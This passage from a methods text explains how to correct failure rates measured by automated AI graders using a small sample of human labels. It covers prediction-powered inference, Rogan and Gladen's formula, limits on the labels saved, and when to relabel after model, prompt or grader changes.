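Here *n* is the 200 labelled runs and *N* the other 6,000. The covariance is the share of runs that both human and grader flag minus the product of their rates, or 0.07 − 0.09 × 0.13 = 0.058. The variance of the grader's labels is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113. This makes λ about 0.5, and the corrected rate is 9% + 0.5 × (14% − 13%) = 9.5%. The margin of error falls to about 3.2 points, which would take about 310 human labels without the grader.

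Treating the automated grader as the screen in a stratified sample gives the same result. People found failures in 14 of the 26 runs it flagged (54%) and in 4 of the 174 it cleared (2.3%). The grader flagged 14% of the other 6,000 runs and cleared 86%, so their estimated failure rate is 0.14 × 54% + 0.86 × 2.3%, or 9.5%.

A better automated grader makes much more difference. Suppose that it shares 17 flags with the human graders, while it alone flags 4 runs and people alone flag 1:

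| | 12 and 4 disagreements | 4 and 1 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Value of the 200 labels, untuned | about 200 | about 590 |
| Value of the 200 labels, tuned | about 310 | about 710 |
| The same, with unlimited further runs | about 320 | about 770 |

Each value is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without an automated grader. The values rely on a normal approximation, which is reasonable with 18 failures but would not be with two or three.

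Both versions require the labelled outputs to be a random or correctly weighted sample of the outputs the estimate describes. They also require that the automated grader's instructions were not tuned on those labelled outputs. If Shi and colleagues reused their 182 runs to correct the failure rates, the differences between the grader's labels and the human labels would probably look too small, because 14 rounds of tuning had already reduced them.

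The two methods can give different answers on the same data. If the 100 statements that Agnoli and colleagues checked were a random sample, untuned prediction-powered inference would give 47.1% + (67% − 54%) = 60%, with a margin of about 8 points, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 56.7%. The estimates differ because HallOumi found support for 54% of the checked statements but only 47.1% of the full set. Rogan and Gladen's formula allows the share of supported statements to differ between the checked statements and the full set, as long as HallOumi's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample, but gives a narrower interval here.

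Both corrections only move the automated rate towards the rate human graders would have given, so any systematic error in the human labels will carry over into the corrected rate.

### The limit on labels saved

In the first column of the table above, extending the automated grading from 6,000 runs to an unlimited number raises the value of the 200 labels only from about 310 to about 320. The ceiling is:

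effective number of labels = n / (1 − r²)

Here *r*, the correlation between the human and automated verdicts, is 0.61. For 200 labels to be worth more than 400, *r* must exceed 0.71. When people and the automated grader flag at the same rate, *r* equals kappa, so few of the automated graders in this section would exceed that threshold.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the automated grader is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

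Suppose a model fails on 10 of 200 outputs, and the automated grader flags all 10 failures along with 10 sound outputs. The model and the grader are both right 95% of the time, but half of the grader's flags are wrong, and *r*² is only 0.47. Even if the grader scored unlimited further outputs, the 200 human labels would be only as informative as about 380 human labels without the grader.

Automated graders therefore need to be more accurate as models improve. A grader that is 95% accurate can save a lot of work on a model that fails 20% of the time, but very little on one that fails 1% of the time. This is a problem for anyone testing a new model that may be better than any available grader.

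A saving of a third is still worthwhile when physicians or senior engineers do the labelling. For each system, the team should publish the uncorrected automated rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and the table of counts behind the correction. It should also state which labels it used for tuning. Agnoli and colleagues did most of this for HallOumi. They gave both rates and both intervals, and described the direction of the disagreements, so a reader can redo the calculation with a different method.

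### When to label again

Human labels show how accurately an automated grader judged particular outputs under particular criteria. A new model may fail in ways those outputs didn't include, or write so persuasively that the grader overlooks more failures. It is safest to label a fresh random sample of the new model's outputs before relying on the old correction. Agnoli and colleagues had a good reason not to label their own sample, since their coders had no clinical training. But they checked their grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' labels that covered 34 general criteria and other models' answers. In the study, GPT-4.1 graded Google's summaries, and 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation.

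New prompts can invalidate a correction even if the model and the automated grader stay the same. In the example with 12 and 4 disagreements, the correction was −4 percentage points, and the grader's sensitivity was 0.78 and its specificity 0.93. If an easier set of tasks lowers the true failure rate from 9% to 3%, the grader will flag about 8.7% of runs. Subtracting the old 4 points gives 4.7%, more than one and a half times the true rate. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still return 3%, but only if sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Harder or unfamiliar prompts often change both, and only new human labels can show whether they have.

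When a criterion changes, the team first relabels the outputs whose verdicts could be affected, as it would after any ruling, and then compares the automated grader with the new labels. Neighbouring criteria also need checking, because borderline runs may have moved to them.

A new version of the automated grader takes less work to handle, because the team can run it on outputs that people have already labelled and recalculate the correction, provided nobody used those labels to tune the grader. The team may not notice that the version has changed, though. Shi and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro under a preview name, and they note that some such names don't refer to a fixed version of the model.

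Small regular checks can catch unannounced changes if they include enough labels. Suppose people and the automated grader normally disagree on 8% of outputs, and the team labels 50 random outputs each month. The team might investigate when there are nine or more disagreements, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the rate had not changed. If the true disagreement rate doubled to 16%, the count would reach nine in only about 41% of months. With 200 labels a month and a threshold of 25 disagreements, it would reach the threshold in more than 90% of months.
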